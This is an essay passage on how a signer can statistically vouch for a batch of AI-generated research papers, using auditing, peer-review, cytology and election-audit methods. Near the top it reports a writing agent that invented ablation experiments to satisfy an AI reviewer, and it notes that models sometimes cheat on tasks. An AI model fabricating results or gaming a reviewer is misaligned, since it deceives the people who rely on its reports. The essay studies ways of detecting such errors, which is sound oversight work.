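If a human author reports an experiment that never took place, colleagues call it fraud. Auditors also separate fraud from error, mainly by intent, according to the PCAOB's *AU Section 312*, an older standard. Paragraph .27 of AS 2315 says that auditors who discover fraud should ordinarily consider its implications more broadly than those of an error. The paragraph doesn't explain why, but an archived PCAOB standard on the auditor's duty of care gives a reason: even a properly performed audit may miss fraud, because people conceal it through collusion or false documents. Unlike an accidental error, which can be anywhere, a deliberate one is likely to be where the person who made it expects nobody to look.

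Here, too, the size of an error doesn't indicate its importance. The SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* warns auditors not to assume that intentional misstatements are immaterial just because they are small.

An AI system can hide an error well without intending to, and its intent is hard to establish. In a study by Miyai and colleagues, a writing agent often made up ablations when an AI reviewer complained that there were too few, and the review score improved. Revising a paper until a reviewer is satisfied will favour fabrications the reviewer can't detect, whether or not the agent has anything like a motive. Models have also sometimes cheated on tasks, so whoever signs off on the research can't assume that such errors are accidents.

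In either case, a signer who finds one experiment that never took place should respond as an auditor would, by checking the other reported experiments in the batch and no longer relying on the system's own account of what it did.

### What a revised checklist would catch

Once someone has described an unfamiliar error, a checker can add a step for it. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that ICLR, a leading AI conference, had hired a company to look for invented references in future submissions. The audits suggest the following additions for a signer's readers.

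| Error | Added step | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A reference to a paper that doesn't exist | Look up every reference | A real paper that doesn't support the sentence |
| A score on the wrong scale or from another run | Rerun the final code with the benchmark's own scoring program | Errors in fields that have no such program |
| A method section that doesn't match the code | Read the two side by side | Small differences in long code |
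| An experiment that never took place | Match each result to a log that the writing agent couldn't edit | A real result with a false interpretation |
| A gain from an invalid test | Have a specialist read the test code | A fault in a convention the specialist also follows |
| A claim wider than the study | List what the study didn't test | A wider claim in words nobody listed |

Looking up a reference shows with near certainty whether the paper exists, but deciding whether it supports the sentence citing it takes judgment and is less reliable. Mohammad Hosseini, a research integrity scholar, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased AI citations are the "bigger and more important problem".

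Nguyen and Bagci tested the last step in the table. Their AI auditor had passed some overreaching sentences because each was linked to a narrower claim that the data did support. They then had the auditor start by listing what each study had not tested. It caught four of the five overreaching sentences, up from three, and wrongly flagged 21 of 173 acceptable ones, down from 24. They devised this rule after seeing those five errors, so it may do less well on new papers.

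All these steps are based on failures already found, mostly in computing research. To discover new kinds, a signer could have someone redo a few of the studies from the original question, without first reading the paper, and then explain every difference from the paper. Until then, a clean sample of 60 bounds the rate of only those errors the steps check for, and any other kind could be in all 700 papers.

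## Whether the signer can recognise a flaw

A checklist can direct a reader to a flawed passage, but the reader still has to recognise the flaw. Premise 5 assumes the reader can, and the PCAOB assumes the same of well-run audit firms. Several teams have tested this assumption for research by giving experts papers with known errors, and most of the experts missed most of the errors.

### The formula with a fallible reader

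Suppose a share p of the papers is flawed and the reader has detection probability d. A paper drawn at random leads to a discovery only if it is flawed and the reader notices, which has probability p × d. The chance of at least one discovery in n papers is therefore

1 − (1 − pd)^n

With an error rate of 5 percent, a perfect reader who checks 60 papers has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one flaw. If the reader notices only 30 percent of flaws, the chance of finding one in any given paper (pd) is 1.5 percent, and the chance of finding at least one in the 60 drops to about 60 percent. The signer would find nothing wrong about four times in ten, even in a batch with 35 flawed papers.

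Sixty papers without a discovery put an upper bound of 4.87 percent on pd, by the same calculation as before. Dividing by d gives the bound on p, the error rate itself. These are the figures for an endless batch at 95 percent confidence:

| Share of flaws the reader notices (d) | Upper bound on the error rate after 60 clean papers | Clean papers needed for a 5% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.9% | 59 |
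| 80% | 6.1% | 74 |
| 50% | 9.7% | 119 |
| 30% | 16.2% | 199 |
| 10% | 48.7% | 598 |
| 5% | 97.4% | 1,197 |

If a reader who notices 30 percent of flaws checks 60 papers from the batch of 700 and finds no flaws, up to about 110 of the 700 could still be flawed. The limit was 32 for a reader who notices every flaw.

A signer who often misses flaws can partly make up for it by reading more papers, as the last column suggests, but only if the signer knows d, and even reading every paper cannot give certainty. A reader with a d of 30 percent who reads all 700 papers and notices nothing can rule out nine or more flawed papers, but not eight, because the chance of missing all eight is 0.7^8, or 5.8 percent. If this reader cannot detect some kind of flaw at all, that flaw could be in every paper.

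If the signer doesn't know d, the share of flaws the reader notices, the sample gives no useful bound on how many papers are flawed. Finding no flaws in sixty papers is equally likely when 5 percent of papers are flawed and the reader notices every flaw as when half are flawed and the reader notices one in ten. If the reader notices fewer than about 5 percent of flaws, a clean sample is consistent with a batch in which every paper is flawed. The signer can't estimate d from the sample, because a paper whose flaw the reader misses is recorded as sound. The signer has to get d another way, for example by testing readers on seeded errors, which are known flaws planted in papers.

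The value of d depends on the flaws as well as the reader. The AI reviewer in the earlier example caught 80 percent of the flaws in first drafts but only 35 percent of those that remained after the author's own review. A d measured on one set of flaws applies to another only if both sets are about equally hard to spot.

### Errors planted in medical papers

Medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in papers since the 1990s. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight errors to a paper that the BMJ, a British medical journal, was about to publish, and 221 reviewers sent back comments. The median reviewer spotted two of the errors, and 16 percent spotted none. Nobody found more than five (*The Peer Review Process*). The same year, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues sent reviewers for an emergency medicine journal an invented study with ten major errors, and the reviewers missed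 about two-thirds of the errors.

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 BMJ reviewers the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. On average the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29 to 33 percent. The 30 percent in the example above is based on these results.

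Two of the three groups of reviewers received training after the first paper, but it made little difference. Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. These findings matter for an audit firm's usual remedy, planning and supervision, because short courses are its cheapest form.

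Reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the counts were low because reviewers found one fatal flaw and saw no need to list the other eight, though some reviewers may have done that. The error reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments that can invalidate the whole comparison. Fewer than 40 percent of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection reported it.

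Planted errors might also be harder to spot than natural ones, though natural ones don't seem easy either. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the actual reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

A better objection is that the signer needs to notice only one serious error to count a paper as flawed, and a paper with eight errors gives the signer eight chances. In the 1998 BMJ experiment, 84 percent of the reviewers found at least one error. If d were 84 percent, the bound after 60 clean papers would be 5.8 percent, only slightly higher than for a perfect reader.

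The 30 percent figure therefore suits papers with a single serious flaw, and a higher figure suits papers with many. A good AI system is likely to produce the first kind, which is worse for the signer. If most of its work is sound, its flawed papers will tend to contain one flaw, surrounded by material that gives the reader no reason for suspicion.

Journal reviewers are also unpaid and usually have only the manuscript. A signer who spends a day on each paper, with access to the code and data, might do better. Two experiments published in 2026 gave readers some of those advantages.

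### Errors planted in an AI-written paper

DiscoveryAgent is an AI system that analyses data over many rounds and keeps a detailed log of each step. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) had AI generate a paper from one of the system's runs, about predicting how mutations affect proteins, and then planted 36 errors that misrepresented the code or the logs. They chose these from 75 candidates after removing duplicates, easy errors and errors that would have been almost impossible to find in the time allowed.

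Eight machine-learning researchers then reviewed the paper for up to an hour each. Four had the paper and the code, and could not use AI tools. The other four also had the logs and an audit agent, an AI system that answers questions about the logs and code but can't alter them.

| | Paper and code only | With logs and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
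| Share of the 36 planted errors | 0.7% | 9.7% |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

An average of 0.25 means that one person in the first group found one planted error and the other three found none. Those three did report problems, and some may have been real faults in the original paper, which Queen and colleagues would not have counted because they scored the reports only against their own list. But a signer relying on any of the three would not have known about 36 false statements.

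The audit agent seems to have helped a great deal, although readers who had it still missed nine errors in ten. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the agent, because the second group also had the logs. The errors also suited the agent, because each was a contradiction between the paper and the record, which a program with access to the record can look up.

Detection rates measured on groups of four are very uncertain. If one reader in four notices something wrong with such a paper, the 95 percent interval for the true share runs from under 1 percent to about 81 percent. If the true share is at the lower end, finding nothing wrong in 60 papers would put no limit on the error rate. The hour is also short for a paper and a large body of code, and a signer with a full day should find more.

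Some flaws can be recognised only with subject knowledge, however long the signer looks. In a study of immune cells, the same system grouped genes into families of related copies by the first letters of their names, so it wrongly treated all genes starting with "CD" as one family. This undermined the conclusion of that round of work. The code did exactly what its author intended, so a reader without training in biology could see nothing wrong with it. Later auditing found the mistake.

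### Coding errors in published studies

The other experiment used real errors. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published social science article with its data and code. The organisers knew of coding errors in these articles but had not made them public. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for errors and propose further tests.

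Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to do everything through ChatGPT without reading the article or the code themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

A major error here is one that could in principle affect the result, such as a mistake in how the code defines a key variable. On average, the teams missed about 85 percent of the known errors. If a signer's readers noticed 15 percent of flaws, finding none in 60 papers would put an upper bound of about 32 percent on the error rate.

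Nearly all the human-only teams reproduced the results of articles that contained coding errors. Rerunning code shows that it produces the published number, but faulty code will produce the same wrong number every time. A signer who takes a successful rerun to mean the work has no flaws has checked for one kind of flaw and learned little about the others.

The study gives mixed evidence against using AI to help with checking. The human-only teams found significantly more major errors than the AI-assisted teams. But the share of known errors that the AI-assisted teams missed was only about 4 percentage points higher, and the interval for that difference runs from 5 points lower to 14 points higher.

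The events also used old tools, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and took place between February and November 2024, so the AI-led teams' 37 percent no longer reflects what AI can do. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that AI agents can now reproduce social science results. But reproducing a result and finding an error in it are different skills, as the human-only teams showed.

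People with AI help found fewer major errors than people without it in one experiment, and fourteen times as many planted errors in the other. The tasks, tools and group sizes all differed, so a signer can't tell from these results how an assistant will affect their own readers' ability to find errors. They would have to measure d while those readers use the assistant.

### When flaws are rare

All of these test papers had at least one flaw, and usually several. A signer with a good AI system may read for weeks without seeing a flaw, which could make it harder to notice one when it appears.

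Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to give up sooner on each picture.

Reading a proof is different enough from scanning a picture that the numbers shouldn't be transferred directly, but the direction of the effect is worrying. If a reader who normally notices 30 percent of flaws lost the same proportion of their skill as those observers did, d would fall to about 23 percent, and the bound after 60 clean papers would rise from 16 to about 22 percent. This applies more to better batches, and each clean paper gives the reader another reason to skim the next.

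### Flaws that experts disagree about

A detection probability makes sense only if there is a fact about whether the paper is flawed. Sign errors and invented experiments meet that condition. But a signer who also wants to vouch that the studies were well conceived needs a standard that experts share, and experts often disagree about what makes a study well conceived.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement rose to 68 percent among preferences they held with strong confidence after the discussion. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because somebody had misread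 the proposal.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. They estimated that experts would agree with the recorded preference 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and almost all the models scored close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

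The 77 percent figure is generous to human judgment because it comes from pairs that the experts felt strongly about and scored far apart. But proposals are probably harder to judge than finished papers, which have results. When experts split almost evenly, nobody can tell whether the reader who objected had found a flaw. Baig and colleagues' discussion stage is worth copying because talking for a few minutes can expose a misreading. Discussion won't settle a real difference of opinion, so a signer would do better to leave the quality of the ideas out of the attestation.

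### The audit of OpenAI's ten proofs

Mathematicians largely agree on what counts as an error, which should make proofs a favourable case for premise 5. In August 2026, two months before its much larger release, OpenAI published ten mathematical results that an internal model had found. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote versions that the proof checker Lean could verify. Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 assessments of the ten results in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) to see how much human reviewers had established.

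Every chapter had at least one assessment. Chapter 5 had three, while Chapters 4, 6 and 9 had one each. Their depth varied as much as their number. Some reviewers worked through constants and lemmas, and others concentrated on the structure of the argument or the clarity of the writing. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish four outcomes:

- A *confirmed mathematical error* is a false statement, an invalid inference, a violated hypothesis or a counterexample that others can reproduce.
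- An *unresolved proof gap* is a necessary step without enough justification for anyone else to verify it.
- An *expository omission* is a missing derivation that a reader can fill in without changing the claim. In Chapter 10, for instance, the manuscript calls one optimisation "direct" without showing the steps.
- *Verification incomplete* means that the reviewer did not check deeply enough to judge the step either way.

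No confirmed error in a main result remains in the 18 assessments. That is good news, but it doesn't mean all ten proofs have been verified. One reviewer of Chapter 1 recalculated a central constant and got the same value, about 0.6044, but explicitly did not claim to have rederived all the estimates behind the theorem. The matching value is evidence for the part of the argument that produces the constant, but not for the estimates that nobody rederived.

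The difference between finding no error and verifying can be put in terms of d. Suppose that a proof has a 10 percent chance of containing a serious error before anyone reads it. If a reviewer then reports no error, the chance becomes

0.1 × (1 − d) / (1 − 0.1 × d)

If a proof has a 10 percent chance of containing an error, a reviewer's failure to find one lowers that chance by an amount that depends on the reviewer. It falls to about 0.6 percent if the reviewer works through every step and would catch 95 percent of errors, and to 7.2 percent if the reviewer would catch 30 percent. It stays at 10 percent if the reviewer comments only on the exposition and would catch none. All three could truthfully write "I found no errors", but only the first has come close to verifying the proof. A reader can't tell their reports apart unless the reviewers say what they checked.

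Neither of Chapter 8's two reviewers found an error. One recommended minor revision, and the other recommended major revision because several analytic steps were too compressed to verify completely. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as "verification incomplete" and object to averaging the two recommendations, since an intermediate verdict would hide that one reviewer could not follow the whole argument.

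Chapter 6 shows the opposite failure, in which a reviewer sees a flaw that isn't there. An early audit reported that a lemma about repeated quantum games had a condition the wrong way round. The manuscript gave the probability of losing a round, written as the symbol for winning with a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the audit criticised a formula about winning. The objection was plausible for that formula and could even have supported a counterexample to it. The public audit withdrew the objection after the typeset page was checked.

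An auditor would call this an incorrect rejection. These errors usually lead to more work and a corrected verdict, as this one did. But the same software could just as easily have turned a wrong formula into a right one, and nobody would have gone back to the typeset page because there would have been no complaint to investigate.

Sienicki and Sienicki helped produce the assessments they evaluate, including the one on Chapter 6, and acknowledge that they are therefore not independent. The eighteen documents also cannot be counted as the work of eighteen independent reviewers. The Lean versions provide separate and much stronger evidence for the statements they encode, but someone still has to confirm that each encoded statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript.

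A signer has to decide how to count a paper that a reader could not fully verify. Auditors face a similar problem when documents for a sampled item are missing. Under paragraph .25 of AS 2315, they don't need to examine the item unless treating it as misstated would change their conclusion about the account, in which case they should consider another way to examine it.

Suppose a signer's readers verify 55 of the 60 papers without error and report "verification incomplete" on the other five. Counting those five as sound gives the usual upper bound of just under 5 percent on the share of flawed papers. Counting them as flawed raises the bound to about 17 percent. A signer who wants the lower bound has to get the five papers verified rather than drop them or replace them with easier ones. The papers that readers struggle to verify may well be the most likely to be wrong.

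### Whether checking is easier than producing

One objection is that checking work is easier than producing it. A proof that took years to find may take an afternoon to follow. A computer may need months to split a large number into its prime factors, but anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying them. If research in general were like this, a signer could vouch for work they could never have done themselves.

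The reply is true of much research, but it is too weak to support premise 5, which requires a d close to 1. One task can be easier than another and still be too hard to do reliably. BMJ reviewers who missed two-thirds of the major errors may still have had an easier job than the people who ran the trials.

Checking is easy and reliable when the work includes something a checker can test directly and any failure would be obvious. Examples include the factors of a number, counterexamples and computer-checked proofs. Reproducing a result from its code is nearly as good. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the human-only teams that succeeded took 82 minutes on average, surely a tiny fraction of the time the original study took. They knew what number they were looking for, so they could tell whether they had found it.

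A reader looking for coding errors has no such target and must notice unprompted that a line is wrong or missing. The same teams had most of seven hours for this task and still missed most of the known errors.

Checking research is sometimes hardly easier than producing it. To find out whether a literature review left out studies that contradict it, a checker has to search the literature again. To verify a compressed step in a proof, a mathematician has to supply the missing argument, which may be most of the work. The amount of output can also make checking hard. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* considers a future in which AI models write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to parse, making it very difficult to tell whether the models are acting as intended.

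The reply also compares a person who checks with a person who produces, whereas the signer checks work that an AI produced. With AI-generated papers such as those in OpenAI's October release, a careful reading can take longer than the computing did. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, Farach and colleagues (2026) asked teams to produce an empirical paper with several AI tools. Farach and colleagues found that the tools generated material faster than the teams could evaluate it together, which they call a consumption bottleneck. This was a small pilot under deadline pressure, so it can't show how common the problem is.

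Even reproducing studies, the easy kind of checking, is expensive across many papers. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 per study across ten leading economics journals. At that price, reproducing all 700 papers would cost about $256,000 and would leave in place any coding error that produces the same wrong number each time.

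## Changing how the sample is drawn and tested

The simplest way to use 60 days of expert reading is to draw 60 papers at random, with equal probability, and read each once. Auditors, medical laboratories, election officials and statisticians have developed other methods, five of which could be applied to research. Each makes one or two of the premises easier to defend, but most use readings that would otherwise tighten the bound on the batch.

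### More weight on results that others rely on

A plain random sample gives a lemma that forty papers rely on the same chance of selection as a paper nobody will cite. The PCAOB lets auditors sort items into similar groups, sample each group separately and add up the projected errors. It also accepts random selection in which an item's chance of being picked is proportional to its size. Size is usually an amount of money in an audit, but for a batch of papers it could be the number of other papers that rely on the result.

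Suppose other papers in the batch rely on 100 of the 700. The signer can split the 60 readings in proportion to the size of the two groups, or give each group 30. If every paper read is clean, these are the largest numbers of flawed papers that could remain, each at 95 percent confidence:

| Readings (relied-on papers / others) | Among the 100 relied-on papers | Among the other 600 | In the whole batch |
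|---|---|---|---|
| 9 / 51 | 27 | 32 | 32 |
| 30 / 30 | 8 | 55 | 55 |

This helps with the part of premise 1 about harm. The signer learns much more about the papers that could do the most damage, but can only make a weaker claim about the batch as a whole.

Sampling by size can require less checking. The signer gives each paper a weight of 1, plus 1 for every paper that relies on it. In the earlier example of one false lemma and 40 papers that use it, the lemma's paper has a weight of 41 and the whole batch has a weight of 740, if nothing else in the batch is relied on. The signer then draws 60 times, with chances proportional to weight. This raises the chance of drawing the lemma's paper from 8.6 to about 97 percent. If all the draws are clean, flawed papers make up at most 4.9 percent of the total weight, or 36 units. Since every paper weighs at least 1, there are at most 36 flawed papers,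 slightly more than the limit of 32 from an equal-chance sample. The limit rises when papers rely on each other more. With a total weight of 2,100, it would be 102.

The signer could also group claims by type, which helps with premise 2. Interpretive statements can be far less accurate than statements about data, as they were in the reports by the AI system Kosmos, and a separate error rate for each type stays usable when the mix of types changes. But each type then needs its own sample. If the signer checked 20 claims of each of three types and found no errors, that would only put an upper bound of about 14 percent on each type's error rate.

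Both methods require knowing, before the sample is drawn, which results matter, and citations within the batch can't show who outside it will later rely on a result.

### Random and targeted rereading of cervical smears

American laboratories have for decades rechecked a fixed share of work that somebody has already passed. In a cervical smear test, a technician looks through a microscope for cells that could become cancerous. Most slides are negative, and a missed abnormality can delay treatment. Federal rules in the eCFR, the online edition of the US regulations, require a supervisor or a suitably experienced technician to review at least 10 percent of the cases that technicians call negative before the laboratory reports the results. The laboratory must select cases at random but also include patients with a higher than average chance of cervical cancer, so the rule already combines a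 random sample with a targeted one.

The statistical objection to the random part is that missed cases are too rare for it to find many. Less than 1 percent of rereviewed negative slides turn out to be clearly abnormal, according to *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a 1997 report from the CDC, the US public health agency. In the report's example, a laboratory reads 1,000 slides, finds 20 abnormal ones and misses 5 among the other 980. Its false-negative rate is 5 out of 25, or 20 percent, and a higher rate may call for an investigation. If the laboratory rereads 98 of the 980 negatives at random, it has about a 59 percent chance of seeing none of the five it missed.

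That assumes the second reader catches everything. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) cites a trial in which rereading caught only 30 percent of the mildest missed abnormalities and none of the more serious ones. At a 30 percent catch rate, the chance of finding none of the five rises to about 86 percent. Most American laboratories that measured themselves by rereading reported catching well over 95 percent of abnormal slides, but large blinded studies put the figure at around 80 percent. The laboratories had made the mistake that premise 5 invites, which is to treat a second reading that finds no errors as proof that the first was accurate.

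In two studies of smear tests, targeted rechecking found more errors than random rechecking. Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues (2008) compared three ways of checking 6,135 smears in *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review...*. Random review of 10 percent of the negatives found 7 missed cases. Review of negatives chosen by clinical risk found 32 but took twice as long, so it found a little over twice as many per hour. A quick look at every slide before the full examination took the same time as the risk-based review and found 132. *Percentages of cervical cytologic diagnoses as a quality assurance method* (1998) reports a false-negative fraction of 5.9 percent when rereading was concentrated on clinics with many abnormal results, compared with 3 percent when a random tenth was reread.

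The case for a quick look at everything is weaker than it appears from the count of 132. In *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control for Gynecologic Cytology Diagnoses*, Utagawa, Shirata and colleagues (2008) gave 3,067 negative slides a rapid second look and fully reread 370 of them, about a tenth. The rapid look found 77 abnormalities, including 5 high-grade ones, and the full rereading found 22, including 4 high-grade ones. Full rereading found more than twice as many abnormalities per slide, so the rapid look probably missed many. Utagawa and colleagues still preferred the rapid look for preventing missed cases, and asked of the 10 percent rule, "why do only 10% of women receive this level of care?"

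They ask about rereading as a way to remove errors. Rereading can also measure a laboratory's false-negative rate, but only if it is random, according to the CDC report. A signer needs both random and targeted readings. Targeted readings help with premises 3 and 4 because the signer can direct them at papers that share a suspect dataset or at a kind of error the AI system has made before. But they leave fewer readings for the random sample, as individual checks of critical papers also do, and they fail where the signer's suspicions are wrong.

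### Seeded errors

A laboratory can test its second readers by adding slides it knows to be abnormal to the pile for rapid review. At least two laboratories were doing this when the Welsh screening programme began in 1999, according to *Technological advances* (Castanon, 2020). Planting known errors in papers tests the people who check them in the same way, and gives the detection probability, d, that premise 5 requires.

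Suppose the signer plants one flaw in each of 20 papers and mixes these with the random sample. The readers notice 8 of the 20, so the estimate of d is 40 percent. With only 20 trials, the 95 percent interval runs from about 19 to 64 percent. If they then find nothing wrong in 60 real papers, the limit on the error rate is 4.87 percent divided by d:

- at a d of 64 percent, 7.6 percent;
- at 40 percent, 12.2 percent, or as many as 83 papers in the batch of 700;
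- at 19 percent, about 25 percent.

A careful signer uses the last of these. Its confidence level is at least 92.5 percent, because the sample has a 5 percent chance of being misleading and the lower limit for d has a 2.5 percent chance of being too high.

Seeding more flaws narrows the interval. If readers noticed 40 of 100 seeded flaws, the lower limit for d would be about 30 percent and the limit on the error rate about 16 percent. But the extra 80 seeded papers would take 80 days to read, longer than the sample itself. Putting many flaws in one paper would reduce the reading time, but a paper with ten flaws may put the reader on guard more than a paper with one would.

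Readers shouldn't know which papers contain seeds, and the seeds should appear throughout the real work. People miss more when there is little to find, so a d measured in a separate test full of flaws could overstate how often readers catch flaws in a long run of good papers. Regular seeds may also keep readers alert. The signer must keep a list of the seeds and restore the original papers afterwards, since a forgotten seed would leave a new error in the batch.

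The main weakness is that planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. An inserted sentence may clash with the text around it, while a real mistake fits the argument that the AI system built on it. If readers who notice 40 percent of planted flaws notice only 20 percent of real ones, the limit after 60 clean papers is 24 percent instead of 12. Real flaws could also be easier to find than planted ones. Real flaws that the system missed in its own earlier work would be better ones to plant, if the signer has a collection of them. Even these test only for known kinds of error, so premise 4 remains open.

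Renshaw and colleagues measured detection without planting anything. In their laboratory, one technician viewed each of 51,792 slides for 45 to 90 seconds, and another then examined it fully without knowing the first verdict. The researchers calculated the share of abnormal slides found in the full examination that the quick look had also caught. Dividing 100 percent by that share gave a correction factor for the number of abnormal slides that the full examination had missed. After correction, individual technicians' detection rates ranged from 64 to 100 percent, which is a good reason to measure d for each reader.

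Two people reading the same papers independently could also provide an estimate of d, the share of flaws a reader notices. If reader B finds ten flawed papers and reader A also flagged four of them, A's d is about 40 percent. This method only works if the papers contain some flaws, and it doesn't count flaws that both readers miss. With the earlier mix of easy and hard flaws, it would estimate each reader's d at 91 percent when the true figure is 80 percent.

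### Sampling until the evidence is strong enough

A signer who finds one flaw in 60 papers may reasonably want to read more before deciding, but that option raises the chance of passing a bad batch. Suppose the signer will sign if all 60 papers are clean, or, if exactly one is flawed, will read 33 more and sign if those are clean. Either rule on its own (no flaws in 60, or at most one in 93) would pass a batch with a 5 percent error rate no more than 5 percent of the time. Used together, they would pass it about 7.3 percent of the time, because a batch that fails the first test can still pass the second.

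Election officials can check a reported result against a random sample of paper ballots with a risk-limiting audit, a method developed by the statistician Philip Stark. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong outcome. The audit starts from the hypothesis that the reported outcome is wrong and keeps drawing ballots until the evidence rejects that hypothesis or people have counted every ballot. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) criticizes audit laws for generally focusing on the size of the first sample, which doesn't control the risk if the audit expands whenever the evidence is weak. Asking whether a sample of 60 papers is enough to vouch for AI-generated research is a similar mistake.

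One such audit, BRAVO, is a sequential probability ratio test, as *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) explains. A version for papers compares an error rate the signer couldn't accept, say 5 percent, with one the signer hopes for, say 1 percent. After n papers, of which k are flawed, the signer calculates

T = (0.01/0.05)^k × (0.99/0.95)^(n − k)

Each clean paper raises T by about 4 percent, and each flawed one divides it by five. The stopping rule for a 5 percent risk is to sign when T reaches 1/0.05, or 20, and otherwise to go on until every paper has been read. If the true error rate is 5 percent or more, T has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20, however often the signer looks. With a perfect reader, the signer can stop at these points:

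| Flawed papers found | Papers read before signing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73 |
| 1 | 113 |
| 2 | 153 |
| 3 | 193 |

These figures assume an unlimited number of papers, and the exact figures for a batch of 700 are slightly lower. The flexibility requires more clean papers, since a sample of fixed size would need only 59 for the limit in the first row. Auditors don't have to recalculate after every item, and *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) notes that larger rounds are usually more efficient.

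Staged sampling strengthens premise 1 by fixing in advance what happens after a bad result, but it may require checking the whole batch. Election auditors can set a maximum sample size and count every ballot if they reach it without confirming the outcome. A signer who can't read 700 papers can also set a maximum, and refuse to sign if they reach it without confirming that the batch is good enough. This keeps the risk of signing for a bad batch below 5 percent, although some good batches will go unsigned.

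*RiLACS* (2021), which assumes a trustworthy paper record, says that election auditors know the true outcome with certainty once they have inspected all the ballots. Reading all 700 papers gives no such certainty if readers miss flaws, so the signer has to multiply both error rates in the test by d. At a d of 40 percent, the number of clean papers needed rises from 73 to 185.

### AI grades corrected by expert grades

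An AI grader can assess every paper in the batch, but its grades may be consistently too high or too low. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how a small set of trusted grades can correct a large set of doubtful ones. When used to estimate an average, the method is a version of the difference estimator from survey statistics.

Let a grade be 1 for a flawed paper and 0 for a sound one. Experts grade n papers drawn at random, and the AI grades those and the other N. The estimated error rate is

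(average AI grade on the N other papers) − (average of AI grade minus expert grade on the n papers)

Angelopoulos and colleagues call the second part the rectifier. It measures how far the AI's average is off, and subtracting it removes the bias because the same bias appears, on average, in both parts. If an AI called every paper flawed, the first part would be 100 percent and the rectifier would be 100 percent minus the share of papers the experts found flawed. Subtracting the rectifier would leave the experts' share. This works only if the papers the experts grade are a random draw from the same batch and nobody has used the experts' grades to train or tune the AI.

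The 95 percent interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of (AI grade − expert grade)/n + variance of AI grade/N)

Suppose experts find 12 flawed papers among 60. The AI wrongly flags two of the 60 and misses one flawed paper, so the rectifier is 1/60, or 1.7 percent. The AI also calls 144 of the other 640 papers flawed, or 22.5 percent. Subtracting the rectifier gives a corrected estimate of 20.8 percent, plus or minus 6.5 points. The experts' grades alone would give 20 percent, plus or minus 10.1 points, and experts would have to read about 145 papers to match the narrower interval. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) tested the method separately and found that the method's intervals contained the true value as often as they should, while those of an earlier method did not.

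But a reviewer shouldn't vouch for a batch that bad, and the method helps much less when flaws are rare. It helps only if the AI's disagreements with the experts vary less than the experts' grades do, which roughly means the AI must misgrade fewer papers than are flawed. If 3 percent of papers are flawed and the AI misgrades 3 percent, its grades add nothing. *PPI++* (2023) points out that poor predictions can make the original method's interval wider than one based on expert grades alone, and corrects this with a weight that reduces the AI's influence when its grades are poor.

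A different problem arises if the AI and the experts agree that all 60 papers are sound. The first variance in the formula is then zero, and the interval can look extremely narrow, even though by the rule of three they could still disagree on 5 percent of the batch. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide intervals that don't rely on large samples. Those would suit this case better, but 60 papers still provide little information about rare disagreements.

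Prediction-powered inference therefore makes premise 1 easier to satisfy when flaws are fairly common. It doesn't help with premise 5, because it treats the expert grades as correct. If experts notice only 40 percent of flaws, the method precisely estimates the number they would notice, which is 40 percent of the true number.

### What to do when a reader finds a flaw

Finding one flaw in a random sample of 60 papers raises the upper limit on the error rate from 4.9 to 7.7 percent, even if the reader catches every flaw in the sample. Correcting that paper doesn't lower the limit, because the unread papers haven't changed. The signer should first find out how the flaw arose. The PCAOB tells auditors to revise their other plans when a sample contradicts the assumptions behind those plans. For example, many errors in customers' debts may mean that the controls over sales are weaker than the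 auditors thought.

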